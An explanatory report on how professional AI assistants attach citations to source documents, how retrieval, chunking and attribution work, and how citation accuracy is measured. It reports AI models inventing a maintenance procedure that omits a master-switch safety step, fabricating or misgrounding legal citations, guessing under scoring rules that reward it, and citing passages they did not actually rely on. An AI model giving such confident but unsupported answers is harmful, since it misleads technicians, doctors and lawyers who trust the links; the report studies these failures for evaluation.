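# Cited answers from professional AI assistants: how well they guard against hallucination, and whether users check them

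## What is a cited answer, and what is the citation meant to prevent?

A cited answer is an answer from an AI assistant that links individual claims to places in source documents, such as a page of a repair manual, a paragraph of a court opinion or an article in a medical journal. Companies now offer these assistants to mechanics, doctors and lawyers, whose questions often have a right answer somewhere in a large body of technical text. AI systems sometimes invent facts. Working from documents should make this less common, and the links give readers a way to catch the invented facts that remain.

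In *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, for example, Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant they had built for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aeroplane. They used the kinds of questions technicians ask, including one about the torque range (how hard to tighten the fitting) for half-inch steel tubing with steel inserts. The assistant searched the manual's 961 pages, ranked page 246 first and answered "450 to 500 inch-pounds", citing Table 205 and the column that contains the figure. This took about 16 seconds. The answer was right, and a technician who doubted it could have checked the range in that table.

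The same assistant failed when asked how to remove a VHF radio antenna. Its search missed the procedure on page 337 and returned five wrong pages, including page 338, which has only a diagram of the antenna. From these pages, the assistant wrote a confidently worded five-step procedure that referred to Figure 203. The manual's procedure has three steps, the first of which is to set the master switch to OFF. The invented procedure omits that step and has the technician disconnect the cable before undoing the screws, the reverse of the manual's order. Like the previous answer, this one shows the user a reference to a real place in the manual.

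### Why models hallucinate, and what retrieval adds

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, which words tend to follow which. It uses those patterns to produce an answer piece by piece, without looking up facts, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A hallucination is a statement by an AI model that is false or has no basis in its sources, but is presented as fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the problem back to translation and summarisation systems that came before chatbots, which also produced plausible text with too little grounding in their source material.

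*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation. It compares generating true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and proves that a model's rate of generated errors is, roughly, at least twice its error rate at sorting. When facts follow no pattern, the model can only guess which statements are valid. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The torque value for one fitting on one aircraft is much like a birthday, because few documents contain it and it can't be worked out from general knowledge.

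Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but according to Kalai and colleagues, most tests of AI models discourage this. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, and the same guess loses eight points on average. The second rule better fits a mechanic tightening a fuel line, for whom a wrong answer can be worse than none.

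Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard remedy for hallucination, and most cited answers depend on it. The system searches a document collection, and the model writes its answer from the passages found. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to an open-book exam. If a model working from memory is asked when a court decided an obscure case, it may make up a plausible year. A RAG system looks the case up in a legal database and gives the record to the model, which only has to repeat the date.

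Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but point out that the incentive to guess returns whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer. This is roughly what happened with the antenna.

### Two claims behind the link

The case for citations as a safeguard consists of two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim for cited answers is that a model makes fewer errors when it writes from retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Magesh and colleagues quote a Thomson Reuters executive who said in February 2024 that RAG in the company's Westlaw research assistant "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, also gives no answer when the medical research on a question is inconclusive, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors.

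The other claim is that the link lets the reader catch the errors that remain. Contrary Research describes OpenEvidence's links as a way for physicians to verify the research behind an answer. This protection works only if the reader opens the source and recognises that it fails to support the claim. (A passage supports a claim when the passage, read alone, establishes it.) Checking takes work in law, where, as Magesh and colleagues describe it, the user must click through to the source, read and understand it, judge how much authority it has and compare it with what the assistant wrote.

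Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 answers are wrong, that readers open the source for half of those, and that opening it exposes the error half the time. On average, readers would catch 2.5 of the 10 errors and miss the other 7.5. Even if better links meant that opening a source always exposed the error, readers would still miss the five errors whose sources they didn't open. Reducing the number of wrong answers protects every user, including those who never click.

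Marketing tends to blur the difference. LexisNexis has advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues found true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. They point out that by that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucination. Under their stricter definition, an answer is hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement.

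### Five ways a cited answer can fail

A careful reader who opens the link can detect a fabricated citation or a misgrounded claim. Opening the link helps much less with the other failures in the table. The legal examples come from tests that Magesh and colleagues ran in spring 2024, the antenna example comes from Ha and colleagues, and the wrench setting example is hypothetical.

| Failure | Example | Does opening the link expose it? |
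|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated citation:** the source, or the text attributed to it, does not exist | Westlaw's assistant described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that is not there | Yes. The reader looks for the paragraph and finds nothing |
| **Misgrounded claim:** the source is real but does not support the claim | Westlaw's assistant cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held | Yes, if the reader understands the passage |
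| **Correct citation to a wrong, outdated or inapplicable source** | Lexis+ AI gave a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022 | Seldom. The source and the answer agree |
| **Omission of a warning or of contrary evidence** | The antenna procedure lacks the step "Set MASTER switch to OFF" | Only if the missing matter is in the linked source |
| **Correct passage, wrong inference** | An answer quotes 450 to 500 inch-pounds correctly, then recommends 45 on a foot-pound wrench (the right range is about 38 to 42) | Not by comparison alone. The reader has to redo the sum |

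Fabricated citations are the best known of these errors, because courts have reprimanded lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT made up. They are also the easiest to catch. Magesh and colleagues consider the subtler errors potentially more dangerous, since a real citation makes a wrong answer look reliable.

A user who checks a citation quickly can miss a misgrounded claim. In the brake section of Tesla's *Torque Specifications*, one row gives 5 Nm for a bolt that holds the front rotor, and the next gives 100 Nm for the nuts on a clamping plate. If an assistant took its number from the wrong row, it would still cite the right page, and a technician who glanced at the page would find the number there. The technician would have to read the row label to notice that the torque was wrong by a factor of 20.

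To recognize an outdated source, the reader needs knowledge that the link does not supply. The abortion answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned. But *Reynolds* describes the test from an earlier case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which was no longer good law. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found the test set out much as the assistant had stated it. A similar problem can arise in aircraft maintenance. The Cessna manual that Ha and colleagues used covers aircraft from 1996 onwards, so the owner of an older Cessna 172 could receive an accurate citation to the wrong manual. Sources can also contain mistakes. The rear-brake table on Tesla's page describes its first bolt as one that attaches the *front* rotor, and an accurate citation would repeat this apparent error.

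Whether a reader can spot an omission depends on where the missing words are. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. To discover this, a reader would have had to read beyond the passage describing the law, as far as the ruling. The omission in the antenna case is harder to spot because the linked figure is a drawing, the missing step is on a different page, and nothing on the drawing would prompt a technician to look for it. A link to a single line or diagram makes checking quicker, but it can also make an omission harder to see.

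Unlike a misgrounded claim, a wrong inference starts from a faithful report of the source and goes wrong afterwards. The source doesn't support the conclusion in either case, but a reader who checks a wrong inference by comparing the quotation with the page will find a match and may stop there. Retrieval also offers little protection against wrong inferences. Kalai and colleagues note that search may not help with miscalculations.

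Researchers do not all define these categories the same way, which matters when comparing error rates. Magesh and colleagues count a citation to an inapplicable case as misgrounded. Computer scientists usually ask whether the answer sticks to the documents the system retrieved, so they could count the same citation as grounded.

### How widely professionals use such tools

Medicine has the most usage figures, though most come from the company concerned. In a January 2026 funding announcement, OpenEvidence reported about 18 million consultations by verified US health professionals in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence clinches $250M series D as AI platform sees explosive growth* relays the company's figure that more than 40% of US physicians use the product on an average day. By May 2026 the company counted roughly 650,000 active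 US doctors, almost two-thirds of the profession. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, 45% used the app, which gives the company's figures some outside support.

Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis introduced in October 2023, is a typical product for lawyers. The lawyer types a question in ordinary language and receives an answer with links to legal documents. Adoption figures for law are older and less specific. Magesh and colleagues gathered figures from early 2024, when at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun to use some form of AI and 14% of 1,200 UK lawyers surveyed used generative AI at least weekly. Use has very probably grown since, and the figures cover AI tools in general, so they give only a rough idea of how many lawyers work with cited answers.

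In maintenance, United Rentals (2025), the world's largest equipment rental company, announced in December 2025 that its Manual Assist AI had more than 4,000 monthly users, by its own count. The tool finds the right manual among thousands, summarises the procedure and identifies the most relevant pages. A year later, the equipment maker Bobcat launched a troubleshooting assistant across its North American dealer network. *From CES to 600 Techs a Day* (Raczon, 2026) reports that 600 technicians use it each day, a figure that presumably comes from Bobcat. Technicians have good reason to want such tools, since earlier research that Ha and colleagues cite found that aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time looking for information. It also found that work on a single connector in an Airbus A320 required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents.

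## How does an assistant link a claim to a page, line or diagram?

An assistant can link a claim to a page only if its software has recorded where each piece of text came from. The software starts recording this when a developer loads the documents. When someone asks a question, the system ranks the passages it finds and gives only the top few to the model. Either the model adds citations as it writes, or a separate step adds them afterwards. A mistake at any of these stages can send the reader to the wrong place, even when the link works.

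### Preparing the documents

Parsing turns a file into text that a computer can search. A PDF records where to draw each character on the page, but often not which characters belong to the same paragraph or table row, so the parser has to infer this. A link to a page only requires the parser to save the page number with the text. A link to one paragraph or drawing also requires a bounding box, the coordinates of the rectangle that encloses it. Programs called layout parsers find these rectangles, or blocks, and label each one as a paragraph, table, figure or caption. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, ran a layout parser on 440 PDFs with a median length of 34 pages and got a median of 388 blocks per document.

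Parsers also misread characters. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2025) describes a search tool for aircraft maintenance manuals that extracts their text with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. On manuals for the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, the model got 1.85% of characters wrong, or about one in 54. That is accurate enough for searching, but one wrong digit changes a torque value. Readers can catch such an error if the citation links to the original page, which shows the printed figure, but not if it links only to the extracted text, which contains the same mistake.

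The system then splits the text into short passages called chunks. Google's documentation for File Search, a tool for building assistants on a company's own documents, gives an example setting of at most 200 tokens (words or parts of words) per chunk. Neighbouring chunks share up to 20 tokens, so a sentence that falls on a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one of them. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes splitting text more finely, into single sentences.

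Chunk size limits how precise a link can be, since the system can't point to anything smaller than a chunk. But small chunks leave out surrounding text that the reader may need, and a row from a torque table means little without its column headings. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by starting every chunk with the title of its source page.

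### Searching and reranking

To search by meaning, the system converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question and looks for the closest chunks. A question about how tight a bolt should be can then match a table headed "Torque", even though they share no words. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

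Many systems then rerank a short list of the results with a slower, more careful method. Jo tested the benefit on the indexes of Boeing 737 manuals, which cover 8,229 tasks, some with nearly the same name, such as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal". A language model wrote about 49,600 test questions, some with deliberate typing errors. Keyword search ranked the right task first for 47% of the questions, and embedding search did so for 61%. Another language model then received each question with the top 50 candidates and returned only a reordered list of their numbers. After this reranking, the right task came first for 79% of the questions and in the top five for 92%.

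Jo's system stops there. It shows the technician the ranked tasks and opens the chosen one in the official manual, because aviation rules require technicians to work from the certified text. An assistant that writes answers has to write them from whatever the search found. Wallat and colleagues, for example, retrieved 30 chunks, reranked them and gave the top five to the model. If an assistant for the 737 worked that way and its search did as well as Jo's, the model would not receive the right task for about 8% of questions. It could still answer, and any page it cited would be a real page about something else, as happened with the Cessna antenna.

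### From marker to link

The model receives the selected chunks, each with an identifier, and marks which chunk goes with which claim. *File Search*, the documentation for a tool from the German company Aleph Alpha, describes a simple version. The model writes numbers in brackets, and the software looks up each number in its records and turns it into a link with the file's title, its address and a snippet of the cited passage. If the model writes 3 where it should have written 2, the reader gets a working link to the wrong passage.

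Tools differ in how precisely their citations locate the evidence. Anthropic's citations give character positions for plain text and page ranges for PDFs, along with the quoted passage. Google's can include a page number, a feature that *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026) announced in May 2026. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes start and end positions that mark the words in the *answer* that the citation covers. For the source, the citation gives the document's identifier and the text supplied to the model.

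In OpenAI's file search documentation, citations have a file name and a single index number. An OpenAI engineer explained in the forum thread *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?* that this number also marks a position in the answer. Developers in another thread, *File Search Annotations reference a file rather than a chunk*, complained that they could no longer trace a citation to a specific passage. A technician given only a link to the 961-page Cessna manual would have to search it again.

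Links can also be missing. If document search is unavailable, Aleph Alpha's tool answers from the model's memory without reporting an error, and the lack of citations is the only sign that this has happened. Anthropic advises developers who extract values from a document to check that each value has at least one citation, because the software does not guarantee this.

### Three ways of producing the citation

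In the simplest method, the model writes citation markers as it generates the answer. Software can check that each marker matches a passage the system supplied, which rules out links to documents that don't exist. But a matching marker doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. If the model also writes out the quotation, it may misquote the passage.

In another method, software copies the quotation from the source. Claude still chooses what to cite as it writes, but it puts the citation in a fixed format, which software converts into the quoted text and its location. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* described the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This protects strongly against fabricated quotations, such as the non-existent paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that Westlaw's assistant described, but not against errors in the sentence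 that the user reads first, which the model still writes itself. The model can misstate a genuine passage or cite one about a different bolt.

The third method looks for support once the answer is complete. Cohere uses a form of it by default when it displays an answer piece by piece. The model finishes the answer, then attaches citations to segments of it. Cohere calls this mode "accurate" because the citations match the final wording more precisely. Its "fast" mode inserts citations as the model writes, but their relevance is slightly less precise. In both modes the model has access to the documents as it writes. Wallat and colleagues describe other systems in which the model answers without any documents, and a search afterwards finds something to cite.

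| Method | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes markers as it answers | The cited passage was among those supplied, if software checks the marker | Whether the passage supports the claim, and whether every claim has a marker |
| Software copies the quotation | The quoted words exist at the stated location | Whether the words support the claim, and whether they apply to the user's case |
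| A later step finds support | The linked passage exists, if it comes from a search of real documents | Whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the model used it |

Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source by comparing characters. Whether the quotation supports the claim depends on meaning, so a person or another model has to judge that, and either can be wrong. A later step could at least flag claims for which it finds no support, as some automatic claim checkers do.

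### Tables, diagrams and scans

Methods that quote text have trouble with evidence that isn't text. Anthropic's feature can't cite images, and it can't cite a scanned document unless the file also contains extractable text, because a scan alone is only an image of the page. A developer can add the text with character-recognition software, though the software will misread some characters. Google's tool can search images directly and returns an identifier that an application can use to fetch and display the cited image.

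An assistant can also work from pictures of whole pages. *VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called visual source attribution, in which a vision-language model receives a question and screenshots of documents. The model returns the answer, the identifier of the relevant document and the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box, which the software draws around the evidence. This works for tables and drawings as well as paragraphs. But the model generates the coordinates the same way it generates words, so they are not guaranteed to match what is on the page.

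VISA counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Two boxes of equal size therefore had to share at least two-thirds of their area. A 72-billion-parameter model with no special training answered 60% of questions about Wikipedia pages correctly but drew only 1.5% of the boxes correctly. After training on examples, a model a tenth of that size drew 54% of boxes correctly when given only the right document, and 38% when it had to choose among three documents.

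Newer models do much better, though even good ones often cite the wrong region for a correct answer. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDFs averaging 41 pages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got both the answer and the region right in 76% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 59%, although its answers alone scored 87 out of 100 on average. The best model with downloadable weights got both right in 22.5%. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

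Part of the difficulty comes from asking models for coordinates. Liu and colleagues gave six open models the same documents and questions under two sets of instructions. Under one, the model wrote coordinates. Under the other, it copied out the words that supported its answer, and a search program matched each quotation to one of the blocks that the layout parser had found. The models located at most 8% of the necessary evidence with coordinates, but between 26% and 47% with quotations. Among correct answers, 82% to 97% had inadequate evidence with coordinates, compared with 39% to 65% with quotations. The models evidently had some idea where the evidence was but couldn't express it as coordinates. One of the smaller models named the right page for 31% of the evidence, but its boxes overlapped the target by at least a tenth in only 6% of cases. For a model like this, a link to the page would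 mislead readers less than a highlighted box.

In the quotation method, the search program takes whatever quotation the model wrote and always returns the best match, so an invented quotation leads to a plausible-looking region instead of an error message. Anthropic's software, by contrast, copies the quotation from the document. Liu and colleagues found that the similarity score could help a system decide when to return nothing. Their method can find a figure only through its caption or notes, and they did not test it on collections that are mostly scans.

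Training on marked-up examples also helps. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) contains about 296,000 questions, each with the supporting region marked. The best open model without such training got both the answer and the region right 25% of the time, while a model a quarter of its size reached 37% after training. Each question concerned a single page, so the models didn't have to find the page first.

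Parts diagrams are harder still. A drawing of a pump typically labels its parts with callout numbers, while the names and torque values are in a list beside it or on another page. If the list gives 50 Nm for item 7, a box around that row supports the torque but doesn't show which bolt item 7 is. The reader also needs a box around the drawing, and needs to know that the two belong together. De Grandis and colleagues left out questions whose evidence was marked in more than one place, so their scores are weak evidence about such cases. Ma and colleagues included such questions in *CiteVQA*, but images made up only 7% of the crucial evidence.

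### Whether the model used the passage it cites

A model can answer from memory and attach a suitable passage afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. In their example, two models are asked for the capital of Germany. One takes "Berlin" from a retrieved document and cites it. The other answers from memory and cites the same document because it agrees with the answer. Only the first citation is faithful, even though the outputs are identical.

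Developers' documentation tends to present citations as faithful. Google says citations specify "which parts of your uploaded documents were used to generate the answer". Cohere says its fast mode inserts a citation at the moment the model uses a piece of context. Neither explains how a developer could confirm that the model relied on the cited passage.

Faithfulness, meaning that the model actually took its answer from the source it cites, matters less to a technician who opens the page and finds the right torque value there than to users who don't open the page and take the link as a sign that the answer came from the manual. It also matters when the manual changes. If a manufacturer raises a torque from 50 to 60 Nm, an assistant that answers from memory may still give 50 Nm and link it to the revised page. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be hard to interpret,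 so a user may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the model has used them properly.

Their test, published in December 2024, used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to give cited answers. They had it answer questions from a set of 1,444 that real users had asked and that could be answered from Wikipedia. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different document, where it had no factual context. Then they asked the same question again. A model that cites the documents it relies on should ignore the stray phrase.

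The model repeated its earlier statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often placed citations by matching words, especially within documents on the right topic.

The 57% is a share of planted cases, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of citations. The experiment doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. Nor does it show that the model answered from memory, since a model could take a fact from one document and cite another that contains the same words. The researchers also had to assume that adding the phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer. They tested only one model, which is now two years old.

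Later work offers a more direct way to measure reliance, which is to hide a passage and see what happens to the answer. De Grandis and colleagues used this to mark the evidence in their question set. For a known answer, they calculated how probable each token was when the model saw the whole page and again with one region covered. The score for the region is

Δ = average log *P*(token | whole page) − average log *P*(token | page with the region covered)

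If covering a table halves the probability of every token in the answer, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. If the table is irrelevant, Δ is close to zero. The researchers took the region with the highest score as the evidence and generally dropped questions where no region stood out. ContextCite, an earlier method they describe, applies a similar idea to text. It removes parts of the material and models how the probability of the response changes.

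The team tested the marked regions by covering them and measuring how the probability of the answer changed in two models. For Qwen2.5, the answer became less probable in 99% of cases, but a high figure was almost guaranteed because the team had used a model from the same family to choose the regions. InternVL2.5 is a fairer test because it comes from a different family, and its figure was 89%. Covering the evidence cut the probability of each token to about half its former value on average, while covering a random region cut it to about 84%. The answers came from the question set, so this check doesn't measure how often a model's own citations are faithful. But a developer could apply the same method to a live assistant by removing each cited passage and recording whether the assistant becomes less likely to make the claim.

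A high score for finding the right region doesn't show that the model drew its answer from there. As a control, Liu and colleagues ignored the models' quotations and searched the document using only the question and the finished answer. This search located between 33% and 43% of the necessary evidence, compared with 25% to 45% for the quotations, so a separate program could cite an answer about as accurately as the model that wrote it.

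### A torque value for two versions of one machine

A wrong answer can have an accurate citation, as this invented example shows. A manufacturer sells a small loader in two versions. On machines up to serial number 5000, 10 mm bolts hold the hydraulic pump, and the manual gives a torque of 50 Nm. Later machines have 12 mm bolts and a torque of 85 Nm. A technician working on a later machine asks for the torque of the pump mounting bolts. The assistant answers "50 Nm" and links to the exact row in the manual for the earlier machines. The row does give 50 Nm, but bolts tightened to that torque on this machine will be too loose.

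The technician's question may not mention the version. Both manuals then match equally well, and the assistant can only guess unless it asks or already has the serial number. Naming the version isn't enough if the stored text omits it. Manuals often print the range of serial numbers only on the cover or in a page heading. If the parser discards headings, or the splitting step separates the row from them, the stored passage reads "Pump mounting bolts: 50 Nm" and nothing in it identifies the machine.

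At the search stage, the two passages differ by little more than a number, so their embeddings are almost the same. The wrong one may rank first because of a trivial difference in wording. An index built only from headings and titles, like Jo's, couldn't separate them if both manuals used the same titles. Reranking can correct the order only if both the question and the passage (or a title stored with it) include the version.

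A filter can prevent much of this. Solovyev and Dwivedi describe labels that a developer attaches to each file and filters that restrict a search to files with a given label. If each manual were labeled with the right serial range, a search for the later machine would not return the earlier machine's manual. But if the labels were wrong, the filter would exclude the correct manual, and the assistant would quote accurately from the incorrect one.

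If the model receives both passages, it may use either. It could take 50 Nm from the earlier manual but link to the later one. That claim would be misgrounded, and a technician who opened the link would see 85 Nm. If both the value and the link came from the earlier manual, the technician would see no mismatch.

Finding the citation after writing the answer can make things worse. Suppose the model has memorised 50 Nm because the earlier manual is more widely available online. The best match in a search for pump bolts and 50 Nm is then the page for the wrong machine. In Liu and colleagues' control experiment, adding the model's answer to the question raised the share of evidence found from 23–29% to 33–43%. A wrong answer would presumably steer the search towards passages that agree with it.

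The link is the last chance to expose the error, but if it opens at the highlighted row, the technician won't see the serial numbers on the manual's cover. With Anthropic's feature, a developer can put the serial range in a separate field that the model receives. This may help the model choose the right manual, but the quotation shown to the technician can't include text from that field. Google's citations return the labels attached to each file, so an application could print "serial numbers up to 5000" next to the torque value for the technician to compare with the plate on the machine.

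## How is the accuracy of citations measured, and how do general assistants score?

A citation can fail because the link doesn't open, the page is about something else, or the page covers the right topic but doesn't support the claim. Researchers measure these failures separately because an assistant can do very well on the first two and badly on the third.

### The main measures

| Measure | Formula |
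|---|---|
| Link validity | links that open ÷ all links |
| Relevance | citations whose page covers the claim's topic ÷ all citations |
| Citation precision | citations that support their claim ÷ all citations |
| Citation recall | claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need a source |
| Fully supported answers | answers in which every claim has full support ÷ all answers |

Suppose an answer makes eight claims and has ten citations. Seven of the citations support their claims, so citation precision is 7/10, or 70%. Six of the eight claims have full support, so citation recall is 6/8, or 75%. The answer fails the last measure because two claims lack full support.

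A high score on precision or recall alone means little. As Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, explain, an answer that cited every page on the internet for every claim would have high recall but low precision. At the other extreme, an answer with eight claims and a single good citation could have a precision of 100% and a recall of 12.5%. Some researchers therefore combine the two in a score called F1:

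F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 72% for the first example and 22% for the answer with one citation.

Researchers disagree about how to score a citation that supports only part of a claim. An answer might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one source for each half. Liu, Zhang and Liang count both citations as correct, because the two sources support the whole claim only when combined. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give each citation half a point for partial support, so precision would be 50%. A method that requires each source to establish the whole claim would give a precision of zero.

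### Why long answers fare worse

If each claim has the same probability *p* of being fully supported, and the claims are independent, the chance that all *n* claims in an answer are fully supported is *p*ⁿ. An assistant that supports 95% of its claims would produce a fully supported answer 66% of the time when the answer has eight claims (0.95⁸), and 36% of the time when it has 20. For 95% of its eight-claim answers to be fully supported, the assistant would have to support about 99.4% of its claims.

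Real answers show the same effect, though less strongly. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) put 11,200 questions from expert web forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. A Claude Sonnet model misrepresented its source in 13.1% of citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one misrepresentation. If misrepresentations were independent, an answer with the average number of citations would contain at least one about 83% of the time. The measured figure is lower, probably because misrepresentations cluster in certain answers and many answers have fewer citations than average.

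### Who decides whether a source supports a claim

People can check whether a source supports a claim by reading both, but this is slow. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, Allen Institute for AI, 2026) reports that experts needed about 90 minutes to assess three research reports on several measures, including citation precision and recall. Most recent studies therefore use a language model, which receives a claim and the text of the source and judges whether the source supports the claim. The researchers then compare a sample of the model's verdicts with human verdicts.

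Agreement between human and AI judges varies considerably. Thakur and colleagues asked human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between full, partial and no support, and they agreed 56% of the time. When the human judges saw GPT-4o's verdict first, agreement rose to 72%, perhaps partly because they deferred to it. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts and the model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on individual citations. Agreement can be higher when the verdict is yes or no. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 93% agreement on a random sample.

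When model judges and people disagree, the model is usually more lenient. Hwang and colleagues found this, as did *InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on automated literature surveys, in which the model judge was more lenient in all four disagreements among 24 cases. But in Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2, one of the judges, rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted.

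Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. An independent person who reassessed 537 of Thakur and colleagues' cases agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judges. The judge's expertise also matters. Hwang and colleagues compared how experts and a model ranked reports on citation recall. The rankings agreed 63% of the time when the questions were close to the experts' field, but 53% when the experts wrote the questions themselves, on subjects they knew intimately. The researchers suggest that people with deep knowledge have more specific expectations of what counts as adequate support. A specialist physician or an experienced mechanic might therefore be harder to satisfy than a model judge.

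A score can double depending on the judge and how partial support is counted. The percentages below come from Thakur and colleagues' counts for the same 6,742 cases.

| What earns credit | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support only | 41% | 46% |
| Full support, with half credit for partial support | 53% | 64% |
| Any support, full or partial | 65% | 82% |

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found a similar spread with newer judges. They had three models check the same 11,943 claims, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with YouTube videos as its sources. Depending on the judge, between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims lacked support. The unsupported claims more often overstated what the video said or added a precise detail that wasn't there, and few contradicted it outright. Judges can reasonably differ over how much exaggeration to allow.

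### How general assistants score

The most detailed recent comparison is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the consulting firm PwC had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. Software extracted each claim and its citation, and an AI model then compared the claim with the cited page. For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

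| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The three models with downloadable weights mostly did worse. Their citations supported the claim in 24% to 51% of cases, and they produced a properly cited report for at most 40% of questions.

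The gap between the middle and right-hand columns is the most important result for users. GPT-5.4 almost always linked to a working page on the right topic, but about half the time the page did not support the claim. A reader who only skimmed the page would usually notice nothing wrong.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. Both choices lower the scores. The paper describes a set of 130 questions, but that number can't produce success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7%. If each model was scored on 30 questions, which would fit those rates, small differences between models may be noise.

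More searching made the citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (such as web searches) from 2 to 150. Over that range, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine many of them, in which case a long list of sources would be a poor reason to trust a report.

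Other studies have found more broken links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten somewhat older systems and found that 5% to 18% of links did not open. They looked for each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links were broken and had no archived copy, so the pages had probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed broken links in their final answers fell below 1%.

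Studies with more generous methods report higher support. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that professional fact-checkers had debunked. A model judge split each answer into short factual statements and checked each one for support anywhere in the answer's cited sources.

| Assistant | Supported by any cited source | Supported by a credible cited source |
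|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen Chat | 74% | 72% |

These scores are higher than Onweller and colleagues' partly because a statement could pass even with the wrong link beside it. The questions were probably easier too, since articles debunking the claims were already online. The researchers used only one model as judge, and its biases could have shifted all the scores.

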